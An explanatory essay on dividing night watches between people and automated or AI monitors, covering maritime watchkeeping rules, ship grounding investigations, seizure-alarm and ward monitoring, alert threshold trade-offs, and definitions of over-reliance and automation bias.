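# Sharing the night watch between people and AI monitors: duties, over-reliance and accountability

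## What a night watch is and what an AI monitor does

A watch is a period during which a named person, the watchkeeper, must keep observing something, judge what they see, act or call for help, and record what happened. The watchkeeper might be an officer on a ship's bridge, a nurse on a night ward, or the engineer on call for a company's servers. Ships, hospitals, aircraft and computer networks run all night, so someone must be able to notice trouble at any hour. Automatic alarms have helped with this for decades. AI monitors are newer systems that use machine learning to interpret sensor data or logs, raise alerts, and sometimes act as well.

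People who share a night watch with an AI monitor have to choose which parts of the job to give it, so it helps to know what those parts are.

### The duties of a watch

Seafaring has unusually explicit rules for keeping watch. They are in the STCW Code, the international standard for the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA) reprints the relevant chapter in its *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) for crews under its jurisdiction. The rules for the bridge amount to six duties.

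The officer must observe continuously by sight, hearing and every other available means, and must judge the situation and the risk of collision or stranding. When there is need, the officer must act, and "shall not hesitate" to use the helm, engines and sound signals. The officer must call the master at once if fog closes in, if traffic causes concern, if a landmark fails to appear on time, if the steering breaks down, or "if in any doubt". Call criteria are written conditions like these, under which a junior or a machine must wake or summon a responsible person. After calling, the officer must still do whatever safety requires before the master arrives. The officer must also keep a record of the ship's movements.

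The rules are most detailed on handovers. An officer may not hand the watch to a relief who seems unfit for it. The relief must wait until their eyes have adjusted to the dark, and must personally check the ship's position, the traffic, the master's orders and the state of the equipment. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the handover must wait. The officer stays responsible even when the master is on the bridge, until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand this. Practice seems looser. *Analysis and Optimisation of Best Practice for Proper Lookout at Night* (Khalique, Bury and Loughney, 2024) reports a survey of 67 experienced officers and masters, of whom only 4.5% indicated that they would verify the visibility when taking over.

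Nurses on a hospital ward have the same duties. They measure pulse, breathing and blood pressure on a schedule, then convert the readings into an early warning score, which rises as the readings get worse. Above a set score, the nurse must call someone. Recio‐Saucedo, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Relationships between healthcare staff characteristics and the conduct of vital signs observations*, surveyed staff at an English hospital where a score of six was the trigger for calling the night team. About 71% agreed that every such patient was escalated. The survey recorded what staff believed, and patient records elsewhere look worse. In *Patient Harm and Institutional Avoidability of Out-of-Hours Discharge From Intensive Care*, 12 of 28 patients who left intensive care overnight arrived on the ward with a score above the calling threshold, and staff escalated two of those 12.

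A nurse's judgement also draws on more than the score. In *'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores*, Clifton, Clifton and colleagues (2015) looked at charts where the score had wrongly triggered an alert or wrongly failed to. Those apparent mistakes were good predictors of the patient's next set of readings. Staff had probably noticed the patient getting worse or better from signs that the score leaves out. A machine that takes over the scoring won't necessarily detect those signs.

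### What changes at night

In nine Japanese hospitals, the median ward had 3.7 patients per nurse on the day shift and 9.4 on the night shift (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2025, *Day and night nurse staffing levels and hospital-associated disability in older adults*). *Temporal patterns in vital sign recording within and across general hospital wards* documents that ward staff mostly take readings in rounds, with long gaps between them on some wards, so even by day they check patients only at intervals. At night, staff miss some of these checks. Recio‐Saucedo and colleagues cite a Scottish study of patients who were already a cause for concern, in which overnight observations were missing for 38% of patients in an assessment unit and 64% on a ward under the night team. Staff skip readings partly because of workload and partly to let patients sleep, and the chart looks the same in either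 case. Of the English staff surveyed, 46% thought that night observations badly disrupt sleep.

Full night vision takes 20 to 30 minutes to develop, and about a second of bright light is enough to lose it, according to Khalique and colleagues. They argue that officers on a modern bridge may never reach it, because even an electronic chart at its dimmest permitted setting is too bright. Looking at a monitor's alert on a screen therefore makes the lookout less able to see what the alert is about. The rules partly compensate for the loss of night vision. The STCW Code allows the officer to be the sole lookout only in daylight, and the British coastguard agency's guidance, MCA's *Bridge navigational safety and risk of collision*, calls for a separate, dedicated lookout in darkness.

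The body clock also makes watchkeepers least alert in the hours before and around dawn, known as the circadian low. The people with the most expertise, such as the master, the consultant or the senior engineer, are usually asleep then. They are on call, but anyone who is woken has to work despite sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, and loses rest that has to be made up later. *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the conference text of the same STCW chapter, entitles a seafarer on call to compensatory rest when call-outs interrupt normal sleep.

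It is not clear how much harm all this does. Morioka and colleagues found that each extra patient per nurse at night, relative to the ward's usual level, was associated with 2.4% higher odds of functional decline, compared with 6.5% for each extra patient by day. The evidence on cardiac arrests in hospital conflicts. *Influence of day-night and weekday-weekend differences on rapid response team performance* found no significant difference between day and night, but cited earlier work in which survival was 15–20% lower at night and on weekends. *Validation of CASPRI, GO-FAR, PIHCA scores in predicting favorable neurological outcomes*, a study of three centres in Iran, linked night-shift arrests to worse outcomes and suggested fatigue, low staffing and unwitnessed arrests as possible reasons.

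### How an AI monitor works

An AI monitor takes in a stream of data, such as a pulse, a camera picture, radar echoes or lines in a server log. Software cuts the stream into short stretches called windows. A classifier, which is a program that has learned from past examples of events and non-events, scores each window for how much it resembles an event. The system compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose. If the score reaches the threshold, the system sends an alert to a phone, a screen or a bedside speaker; otherwise it does nothing. In some systems the alert also triggers an action, such as restarting a failed server.

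NightWatch, an armband for people with epilepsy, shows most of these steps in a real bedroom. *Performance of the NightWatch seizure detection device on the leg* (Krom, Lemmen and colleagues, 2026) describes two sensors, one that measures movement and one that reads heart rate through the skin. When the signals cross certain thresholds, the armband sends an alarm to a base station, usually near the caregivers. In this study, caregivers labelled each alarm the next morning as a seizure, a false alarm or unclear. The paper describes threshold rules and does not mention a learned classifier, so NightWatch is best treated as conventional automation with a design similar to that of an AI monitor.

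The armband also has technical alarms for when it cannot find a pulse, loses its connection, runs low on battery or is off. Without them, the sleeping parent cannot tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that the monitor isn't measuring.

Nelli, a camera-and-microphone system that uses computer vision, is closer to a full AI monitor. In *Automated detection of nocturnal motor seizures using an audio‐video system*, it caught 15 of 16 major convulsive seizures but only 28 of 336 minor ones, so a household worried about minor seizures would be badly misled if told only that it detects seizures. About a tenth of the monitored hours produced no usable data stream, and the detection rates exclude the ten seizures that three patients had during those hours.

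### Thresholds and the arithmetic of alerts

A monitor can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a real event with no alert, and a false alarm is an alert with no real event. If *t* is the threshold, then

- miss rate = P(score < *t*, given an event)
- false-alarm rate = P(score ≥ *t*, given no event)

Some harmless windows, such as those with a child rolling over or a burst of routine log errors, look a lot like events, and some real events look mild, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold *t* catches more of the mild events but also flags more harmless windows, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing missed events and false alarms at once takes a better sensor or a better classifier.

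The trade gets worse as the event gets rarer, because a larger share of the alerts are false. Suppose a monitor checks an eight-hour night in 480 one-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1% per window. Suppose also that a real event occurs once in 50 nights and the monitor detects it 95% of the time. The monitor would raise 480 × 0.01 = 4.8 false alarms a night, or one every 100 minutes on average. Over 50 nights, that makes 240 false alarms and 0.95 true ones, so roughly one alert in 250 is real. If the windows are independent, the probability of a night without a false alarm is 0.99⁴⁸⁰, or about 0.8%, so the monitor would wake somebody needlessly nearly every night.

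The table shows how the same monitor would perform at other thresholds. Its figures hold if the scores for events and non-events follow two bell curves of equal width, centred about four standard deviations apart.

| Threshold | Events caught | False-alarm rate per window | False alarms per night | Alerts per real event caught | Nights between misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 81% | 0.1% | 0.48 | about 31 | about 260 |
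| As in the example | 95% | 1% | 4.8 | about 250 | 1,000 |
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 24 | about 1,200 | 5,000 |

No row is correct in general. The choice depends on what a miss costs compared with a disturbed night, and on who pays.

In actual use, the share of alarms that are true can be much higher than one in 250, largely because the people who wear these devices have frequent events. Shahbakhti, Bosch and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Divergence of True and False Alarms in Pediatric Nocturnal Seizure Monitoring*, checked 2,876 NightWatch alarms against video and found that 742, or 25.8%, were true. But the 65 children in their study had at least one major seizure a week when they enrolled. In the smaller study by Krom and colleagues, the armband gave 83 false alarms and 32 true ones in 245 nights. If it had the same false-alarm rate but the event came once in 50 nights, and it caught 95%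 of events, only about one alert in 19 would be real, so the device would feel much less trustworthy even though it was just as accurate.

Designers can try to reduce false alarms by adding conditions to a single threshold. For children, they had some of NightWatch's algorithms raise an alarm only if the wearer has first been lying still, but some patients sit up as a seizure begins. Making the device less sensitive towards morning might also help, since Shahbakhti and colleagues found that 30% of false alarms fell between 06:00 and 09:00, when children stir and wake. But true seizures happen in those hours too, and the researchers warn that any such change could cause the device to miss a life-threatening one and needs testing first.

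The person who receives the alerts also adapts. People can learn to ignore the device after a long run of false alarms. Long quiet spells can also lead to complacency (checking too seldom) and automation bias (here, doing nothing because no alert came).

### Four ways to share the night

A person and a machine usually share a night watch in roughly one of four ways. These differ in what the person is doing when an alert comes, which affects how serious each of the two kinds of error is.

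| Arrangement | The person at night | What a false alarm costs | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both watch | Awake and observing | A glance | The person may still notice |
| The machine watches, an awake person answers alerts | Awake, doing other work | An interruption | Probably nobody notices until the next round |
| The machine watches, the person sleeps on call | Asleep near an alarm | A waking | Probably nobody notices until morning |
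| The machine acts, a person reviews in the morning | Asleep or elsewhere | An unnecessary action, with no one to stop it | The morning review may not find it either |

An officer who looks out of the window while a radar alarm runs is an example of the first arrangement, and a nurse who does paperwork until a monitor sounds is an example of the second. The third is older than AI. The STCW Code allows a ship's engine room to run unattended for periods if a duty engineer is on call and immediately available, and AMSA reprints those rules alongside the ones for the bridge. Parents who sleep beside a NightWatch base station are also on call, but they don't get the engineer's compensatory rest. Software that restarts failed servers overnight and leaves a log for the day team is an example of the fourth. A household or a ward can also move through several of these arrangements in one night, for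 instance when a parent who has been answering alarms goes to bed.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, from slower oversight, which uses accumulated data to prevent future harm. The 8 a.m. review differs from the rest of the oversight because it can only be the slower kind. Caregivers who label last night's alarms can tell the true ones from the false, but an event the monitor missed leaves no alarm to label, so finding it takes an independent source such as video.

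### Automating each duty separately

Comparing these arrangements stage by stage is more useful than placing them on one scale from "human" to "automatic". *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a system does into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. Observing belongs to the first stage, judging to the second and third, and acting and calling to the fourth.

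A system can automate some of these stages and leave the others to people. A ship's autopilot holds a course but does not look for other ships, so the officer has to keep a lookout and check that the autopilot is steering correctly. With an electronic early warning score, the nurse takes the readings, the software analyses them, and a person carries out whatever follows. NightWatch covers the first three stages, but its only action is to call the parent. The parent, who has just woken up, has to handle everything after the alarm, including deciding whether the child needs rescue medicine or just a blanket.

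Two duties of the watch, recording and handing over, fit the four stages poorly. Recording is the easier of the two, because a machine can log every second, though only what its sensors pick up. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight does not arise by itself and that someone has to assign the roles explicitly. Two ship's officers do this during the handover, when they go through their checks and confirm that they understand each other. When a parent switches on the armband and goes to sleep, nothing equivalent happens unless someone has made a routine of checking that the battery is charged, the connection is live, the base station is loud enough to wake a sleeper, and one particular person has agreed to get up.

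## Dividing the watch on a ship's bridge

On a cargo ship at night, two people normally keep the watch on the bridge while the master sleeps. The officer of the watch is in charge. This officer follows the ship's position and the traffic, decides when to alter course and answers the radio. The lookout is usually a rating (a seafarer who is not an officer) whose only job is to watch, listen and report. Before going to bed, the master leaves night orders, written instructions for the hours ahead that add to the standing criteria for calling the master. In them, the master might list when each lighthouse should come into view, or tell the officer to call a coastguard station at a certain point.

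Machines already do much of the rest. An autopilot steers, and an electronic chart shows the ship's position and can sound an alarm if the ship strays from its planned track or nears shallow water. These systems are conventional automation, as was all the equipment in the accidents described below. Only the camera lookouts discussed at the end of this section use AI.

### What the rules require of a lookout

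Rule 5 of the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) requires the crew of every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. They must use sight, hearing and every other available means that suits the conditions, so that they can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. Radar is one of those other means. As the rule is worded, a camera would be another, but it would supplement people's eyes and ears, not replace them.

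Under the STCW Code, the lookout must be able to give full attention to the job and must not be given other duties that could interfere with it. The extract of the Code that the US Coast Guard's National Maritime Center reprints treats steering as a separate duty, except on small ships where the person at the wheel has a clear view all round and unimpaired night vision.

An officer may be the sole lookout in daylight only if, each time, someone has carefully assessed the situation and established "without doubt" that it is safe, taking into account the weather, the visibility, the traffic and how close the hazards are. Help must also be immediately available. For darkness, the British wording is advisory. After the loss of a container ship in UK waters, the MCA issued a note that "strongly advised" ships not to operate at night with the officer as sole lookout.

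The STCW Code doesn't define a "proper" lookout, and Khalique and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with lookout-keeping to that gap. Their own definition includes a systematic visual search. The eye sees sharply only in a narrow central field, so they recommend dividing the view into blocks of 10° and resting on each for up to four seconds. A sweep of 210° then takes up to 84 seconds, and the officer has to repeat it all night between looks at the instruments. When there is nothing to see, the eyes relax to a focus of a few metres, so an officer facing the window can still miss a distant light. In Khalique and colleagues' survey of watchkeepers, only 10.4% indicated that they would look outside to verify the positions of other vessels.

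### The trials of the 1990s

For decades, some shipowners and governments have wanted to drop the second person from the night watch. In 1991 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for these rules, adopted terms for trials in which the officer was the sole lookout in darkness. About 30 ships took part at first. According to AJOT's *Shipowners call for repeal of MSC Circ.733 prohibiting solo night watch trials*, the early results indicated "at least the same degree of safety and pollution prevention" as the usual arrangement. That article is a press release from Groke Technologies, a Finnish company that sells AI lookouts and wants the trials to resume.

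The IMO stopped the trials anyway. Groke dates the decision to June 1996, when the IMO called on governments to discontinue them indefinitely. But according to a trade report from the time, MarineLink's *"Watch" On The One-Man Bridge Continues*, the trials lapsed under pressure from several member states and then resumed until the end of 1997, after which the members would reconsider the rule. The daylight rule still stands.

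A two-year trial on thirty ships could not have settled the question. If a ship has a serious collision or grounding once in 50 years on average, the thirty ships would have about one between them during the trial. Having a lone officer on watch could double that risk, and the trial would probably not show it.

### An alarm for the watchkeeper

A bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) is meant to detect when a person alone on the bridge falls asleep or collapses. The IMO first made it mandatory in June 2009. It contains no AI and is essentially a timer that the officer has to keep resetting. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) sets out the required sequence of warnings in *Grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023). The timer can run for between 3 and 12 minutes before the first warning. The table assumes the longest setting and a ship moving at 11.2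 knots, BBC Marmara's speed when it hit the rocks.

| Time since last reset | What happens | Distance covered (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 min | A light comes on on the bridge | 2.2 |
| 12 min 15 s | An alarm sounds on the bridge | 2.3 |
| 12 min 30 s | An alarm sounds where the master or a back-up officer is | 2.3 |
| 14 min | An alarm sounds where other capable crew are | 2.6 |

A single action by the officer cancels the sequence and restarts the timer. The officer can press a button, or the system can reset when it receives a signal from other equipment, such as the radar trackball or an infrared motion sensor.

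Resetting a watch alarm is evidence that someone is on the bridge and can move, but it is poor evidence that they are keeping a lookout. Seatrade Maritime's *Yo ho ho and half a bottle of rum* describes the grounding of Lysblink Seaways, whose officer had drunk half a litre of rum. The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) was off, but a separate alarm on the radar sounded every six minutes, and the officer was able to reset it. The owners had to scrap the ship after the grounding.

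More often the crew leave the system off. On BBC Marmara the master left its key on the bridge, and the officers regarded the resets as a nuisance. MAIB would prefer to automate the reset with trackballs or movement sensors, so that nobody is tempted to turn the system off. That would help with a sleeping officer, but less with one who is awake and watching a film, because each movement in the chair could restart the timer.

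Another remedy is to have the alarm activate automatically when a ship leaves port, so that switching it on is no longer a choice. *Human watchkeepers under microscope* (Bensalhia, 2025) attributes this suggestion to David McFarlane, a marine safety consultant. McFarlane expects that such a rule would have to go through the IMO and would take four to ten years to come into force.

### How often the safeguards are missing

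The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) published the flyer *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* in November 2023. It covers the 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and contacts that the branch had completed since the bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) became mandatory. In 20 of them, about a quarter, a lone watchkeeper was on duty at night or in poor visibility, the BNWAS was disabled, or both. Two people died in one of the accidents pictured in the flyer, when the cargo ship Scot Carrier collided with a barge in the Baltic at 03:27 one night in December 2021 and the barge capsized, according to MAIB's *Collision between cargo vessel Scot Carrier and split hopper barge Karin Høj* (2023).

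The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch holds records of 194 groundings of small cargo ships in UK waters between 2008 and 2017. It fully investigated nine, six of which happened on passage. In five of those six, the bridge navigational watch alarm system was off and there was no additional lookout.

These figures can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is to sail this way, because investigators choose which accidents to examine and nobody counts the ships that cross the North Sea safely with one officer and no alarm. They do show that the two safeguards tend to fail for ordinary reasons. Crews of minimum or near-minimum size put daytime maintenance ahead of a night lookout, and some falsify the records to avoid sanctions. The ship's data recorder often doesn't log whether the BNWAS is on, so an auditor can't check later.

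### BBC Marmara: asleep, with a lookout on paper

BBC Marmara was sailing up the west coast of Scotland on 25 July 2021, carrying concrete beams. The second officer took over the watch shortly before midnight, after drinking for about three hours in a crewmate's cabin. Two other crew members later came up to the bridge with three cans of beer that the master had given them. By 00:58 the officer was alone on the bridge.

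At 02:10 the ship overshot a turn, and the electronic chart sounded its off-track alarm 15 times before the officer altered course. The bridge voice recorder picked up loud snoring from 02:48. The ship then crossed its planned track and carried on towards the island of Eilean Trodday. Another alarm sounded at 03:30, and the ship ran aground at 03:32.

The ordinary seaman assigned as lookout was not on the bridge, although the duty table, the hours-of-rest record and the deck log all placed the seaman there from midnight to four. The seaman had been at the same drinking session. MAIB found that the crew routinely falsified such records. A remote audit nine months earlier had found nothing wrong, and MAIB thought an auditor on board would probably have missed the problem too, since audits rarely take place at sea.

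The BNWAS worked when investigators tested it, but it was not running that night. If it had been running and the officer had last reset it at 02:48, it would have sounded in the master's cabin just after 03:00, even on the longest timer setting. That was about half an hour before the grounding.

The chart alarms failed because of their settings. A shore-based service had supplied a voyage plan with a limit of 710 metres to the right of the track on the final leg, but the plan that was loaded had a limit of 1,000 metres. That wider limit reached onto the island, so the ship could hit the island without going far enough off track to set off the alarm. The alarm at 03:30 had a look-ahead of only two minutes.

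A human operator was also keeping watch ashore. At 02:37 the ship set off an alert at the Stornoway coastguard station by entering a zone outside the recommended route. The operator acknowledged the alert but took no further action, because the ship seemed to be heading back towards the route, and then helped a colleague with a rescue off Aberdeen. Nobody called the ship until it had run aground on the rocks.

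### Priscilla: awake, and wrong about the danger

The grounding of the cargo ship Priscilla on 18 July 2018 is a better test of what a second person adds, because the officer was awake for at least the last 43 minutes. MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel Priscilla* (2019) attributes much of the accident to a change of autopilot. When the officer took over at 02:00, the ship was automatically following its track and correcting for wind and tide. He switched to a simpler autopilot that only held a compass heading. He then watched music videos on his phone for about two hours, possibly dozing at times, while a tidal stream of less than one knot pushed the ship south.

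While the ship was steering to its track, the electronics compensated for the tide. After the switch to steering to a heading, only the officer could notice the drift, and he could not reach the chart display, either radar or the BNWAS from his chair.

At about 04:00 he saw on the radar that the ship was off its track. The ship's instructions required him to call the master. He didn't, and MAIB thinks it likely that he was anxious about his mistake. Instead he decided to steer between two islands he could see on the radar, without looking at the chart, which showed a reef between them.

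Two people ashore tried to get the ship's officer to change course. At 04:30 a coastguard officer at Shetland radioed that the ship was two miles from the rocks. The ship's officer promised to alter course, then added "We will see later", and the coastguard took this as settled. An operator at Orkney, who had first raised the alarm although he had no duty to monitor the ship, kept watching. At 04:39 he called again, used the word "warning", and said repeatedly that there was clear water to the south. The ship's officer did not put the chart on the radar screen until then. He turned north instead of south, and the chart's depth alarm sounded a few seconds before the ship struck at 04:43.

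The bridge navigational watch alarm system (BNWAS) was off, as it usually was on this ship. If it had been on, the officer would have had to walk to the console at least every 12 minutes, or about ten times in those two hours, to press the reset button, which was next to the electronic chart. With a movement sensor, which is more convenient, fidgeting in his chair might have been enough to reset the alarm.

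The ship's rules also required a watch order book for the master's night orders, but none was in use. The duty schedule provided for an extra lookout from 22:00 to 06:00, but there wasn't one. The officers saw little value in an extra lookout except in restricted visibility. Yet the lighthouse on the Skerries was in plain sight, and for about an hour it was on the wrong side of the bow, which a lookout who knew where to expect it could have reported.

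### Kairit: the lookout leaves the bridge

Kairit had a lookout until 05:40 on 13 October 2024. The ship was in a traffic lane between Sweden and Denmark when the chief officer sent the lookout to do a safety round and check the holds for water. This was routine when the ship was loaded. The chief officer, sitting in the bridge chair, fell asleep soon afterwards.

*MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (Marine Safety Investigation Unit, Malta, 2025) reconstructs the next hour. Swedish traffic controllers had already called the ship once that morning, when it failed to turn on entering the lane, and thought the officer sounded tired. Now it missed another turn. From 06:18 the Danish authorities tried radio calls, digital radio alerts and the telephone, but none of them woke the officer, who was probably in deep sleep. The master came to the bridge at about 06:50, on time for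 his own watch. He found the phone ringing, the alarms sounding and the ship heading for the Danish coast, and turned it away.

The BNWAS was off, and neither man could remember whether anyone had switched it on. If it had been running from the time the lookout left, it would probably have called the master before 06:00. The noise on the bridge alerted no one, because the only person close enough to hear it slept through it. On Emma Janneke in 2022, radio calls and digital alerts also failed to wake a master who had been asleep on watch in the Dover Strait for at least an hour and a half. That ship had the same manager as BBC Marmara, which had grounded eight months earlier.

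The chief officer had been up from about 07:00 to 22:00 the previous day and then had about two hours to rest before a seven-hour watch. The ship's crew of eight met the legal minimum and filled all eight cabins, leaving no room for a third watchkeeping officer. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit therefore attributed the missing lookout more to pressure on the crew than to complacency. That seems fair, though the pressure doesn't explain why the BNWAS was off, since switching it on takes no crew time. After the incident, the company added a third officer to the bridge team.

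### Royal Majesty: the position that nobody checked

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, even though they were awake and sober and the second officer had two lookouts.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna separated. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last known position, speed and compass heading. Because dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current pushing the ship sideways, the position error grew by about half a mile an hour for more than 33 hours.

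The receiver signalled the failure with a one-second series of chirps, and from then on its small screen displayed "SOL" and "DR". The officers understood these codes, but all of them testified that they had not seen them. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read that mark, so the autopilot kept steering by the false position. The receiver had a connection for an external alarm, but nobody had wired one to it.

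The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. It had worked in earlier failures. But the autopilot also estimated the position by dead reckoning, using the same compass and speed log. Once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both positions came from the same calculation, so they matched and the alarm did not sound before the ship reached the shoal.

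The officers' checks had a similar flaw. Following the master's instructions, they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. The bridge also had an independent radio system, Loran-C, which showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The chief officer and the navigator said they had compared it with the GPS from time to time. The NTSB concluded that nobody had done so deliberately and regularly, possibly because three and a half years of reliable GPS had made it seem unnecessary.

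As the ship neared land, there were also visible signs that it was off course. The chief officer saw a radar target about where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for that buoy, but it was probably a different one, marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. The lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and finally blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action.

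The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge as part of the probable cause, together with poor training by the cruise line, faults in the design and the procedures, and the second officer's failure to act. It also pointed to people's tendency to start using a back-up alarm as their main check, which the researchers Wiener and Curry had warned about in 1980. The depth alarm might have alerted the officers in time, perhaps 40 minutes before the grounding, but someone had left it at the harbour setting of zero metres.

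### Cameras as lookouts

An AI lookout takes over some of the searching. Cameras cover the sea around the ship, and software trained on images of vessels and other objects picks out likely targets. It can combine these with data from radar and from AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. Daylight cameras need some light, but thermal cameras detect heat, so in principle they work in complete darkness.

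*Electronic lookout for increased ship safety*, by Tervo and Lehtovaara, compares a high-definition zoom camera with a human lookout who only just meets the eyesight standard. It was published by ABB, an engineering company that develops such a system. They give a detection distance of 5.7 km for the camera when the target is a seven-metre pleasure boat. For the person they give 2.6 km if they are looking straight at the boat and 0.2 km if it is 30° to one side. For a very large tanker, the distances are 36.9 km for the camera and 34.2 km for the person. They also claim that short-wave infrared cameras can detect vessels through fog, and that long-wave ones can detect boats and debris in complete darkness.

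These are the manufacturer's claims, and the comparison favours the camera more than it appears to. The human distances are estimates, and the test included no human lookout. At full zoom the camera sees an arc of 2.3°, so it would need about 91 views to cover the 210° that Khalique and colleagues ask a person to sweep. ABB's own trial near Helsinki involved two pleasure boats in clear weather, with the camera on a stationary vessel. One of the boats was still detectable at 6.8 km, further than expected. The trial ran from four to six in the morning, which is daylight in a Helsinki summer, but the article doesn't give the month.

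None of this is an independent test of the system at night. Such a test would need real darkness, rain, a moving ship and small boats without lights. It would also have to compare the camera with people several hours into a watch and count false alarms, which ABB's detection distances leave out.

Even a very good camera covers only part of the lookout's job, because Rule 5 also requires somebody to listen for fog signals. The officer still has to judge what the target means, alter course, call the master and keep the log. According to Laursen (2026) in *Tech Talk*, Tervo now doubts that "equivalent or better" is a useful standard for single functions. People on a bridge also do things that no procedure lists. For example, a lookout who knows the passage plan may notice that the officer is distracted and step in. Douglas Owen, a human factors consultant quoted in the same article, says a machine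 would have to be very sophisticated to do that. Tervo thinks an electronic lookout is most useful in good weather on the open sea, when little is changing and people get bored.

### A second person or a better machine

According to Laursen, MAIB said in its July 2025 annual report that humans do not make good monitors, that they find other things to do when under-stimulated, and that they can be reluctant to use functions that would warn them of trouble. It called for a radical rethink of the watchkeeper's role after a run of collisions, including that of the Solong. A bridge watch lasts at least four hours, but according to a textbook cited in the BBC Marmara investigation, vigilance can slip within five minutes and very probably does after 20.

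MAIB argues for a lookout mainly for reasons other than eyesight. Even a second person who monitors poorly gives the officer someone to talk to, makes it awkward to fall asleep or start a film, and can shake the officer awake or fetch the master. But crews can leave out a lookout as easily as they can switch off or silence a technical safeguard, and on these ships they did both.

The Royal Majesty is the hard case for this argument because its lookouts saw the lights and the shoaling water and reported them to the one person who could act, but he trusted the screen instead. A lookout adds little if the officer can dismiss a report without checking it and nobody else hears about it.

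A camera would have the same problem. On Priscilla it would have reported islands that the officer had already seen and was steering for. On Royal Majesty its alerts would have added to the lookouts' reports. On BBC Marmara and Kairit, an alert that sounded only on the bridge might not have woken anyone. An alert that also sounded in the master's cabin when the officer failed to respond would have had a much better chance of waking someone, but the BNWAS already does this when it is switched on.

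In March 2023 the Netherlands, Germany and the International Chamber of Shipping asked the IMO to withdraw its ban so that trials with a single watchkeeper could start again. They argued that new detection technology may surpass human abilities and that the old rule holds back work on autonomous ships. Liberia later made a similar case, and the IMO's safety committee referred the papers to a sub-committee meeting in February 2025. The chief executive of Groke, which sells such AI, goes further, claiming that AI has "disproven" the original worries about a single watchkeeper.

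Supporters also make a more practical argument. A Dutch shipowners' representative points out that a rating who doesn't stand a night watch can work by day, which would reduce stress on everyone. The accidents partly support this, since crews were already leaving out the lookout to get the maintenance done. They also show which arrangements a new trial should compare. A lone officer with a working camera and an alarm that reaches the master may well be safer than a lone officer with neither, which is how some ships sail now. A trial would need far more than thirty ships to tell from accidents alone whether that officer is also safer than one with an attentive lookout.

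## What counts as over-reliance

Investigators blamed the Royal Majesty grounding partly on over-reliance. But nobody can check every instrument all the time, so saying the officers relied too much on the GPS requires some idea of how much reliance would have been right.

### A definition with costs in it

Over-reliance is depending on a machine more than its reliability and the cost of its errors justify. For a single check, suppose that

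- *p* is the probability that the machine has missed something
- *d* is the probability that the check would find it in time
- *L* is the loss that finding it would prevent
- *c* is the cost of the check, including lost sleep and other work left undone

Skipping the check is reasonable if *p* × *d* × *L* is less than *c*, and over-reliance if it is more.

The monitor from the earlier example misses one event in 1,000 nights. If getting up once a night would catch half of those misses, each check prevents 1/2,000 of a loss on average, so it is worth making only if the loss is more than 2,000 times as bad as getting up. A parent whose child could die would probably get up, while an engineer with the same monitor, whose website might load slowly for an hour, would rightly stay in bed.

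The definition depends on what the watchkeeper did and could have known, not on the outcome. A nurse who never looks at a monitored patient may be over-reliant even if a year passes without harm, and a patient may be harmed even when the nurse checks as often as anyone could ask.

Gaube and colleagues describe appropriate reliance as intervening when the AI is wrong and trusting it when it is working well. A watchkeeper usually can't tell which case applies without checking, so this definition describes the goal but doesn't determine how often to check.

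### Complacency, automation bias and ignored alarms

Complacency is checking a machine, or what it watches, less often than the situation calls for. Automation bias affects decisions, and can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because the machine gave no alert (an omission error).

Complacency often leads to automation bias, but each can occur without the other. A nurse who should check a patient every hour but hasn't for three hours is complacent, even if the patient is fine. If the patient has got worse and the monitor hasn't sounded an alarm, the nurse has also made an omission error. Another nurse might check carefully, see that the patient is grey and sweating, and still do nothing because the monitor shows normal readings. This nurse shows automation bias without complacency. The second officer of the Royal Majesty made a similar mistake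 when he heard the lookouts' reports but kept trusting the screen.

Ignoring alarms that are usually false is closer to the opposite of over-reliance, because the person is using the machine too little. Researchers call this disuse. After an accident, it is easy to confuse with complacency, because in both cases nobody responded to the problem. But telling people to be more sceptical of the machine, which might help a complacent watchkeeper, would make things worse for one who already dismisses its alarms.

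### Trusting an alert and trusting silence

*Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses the researcher Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting because the machine gave a warning. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means doing nothing because the machine indicates that all is well. Undue compliance produces commission errors, and undue reliance produces omission errors.

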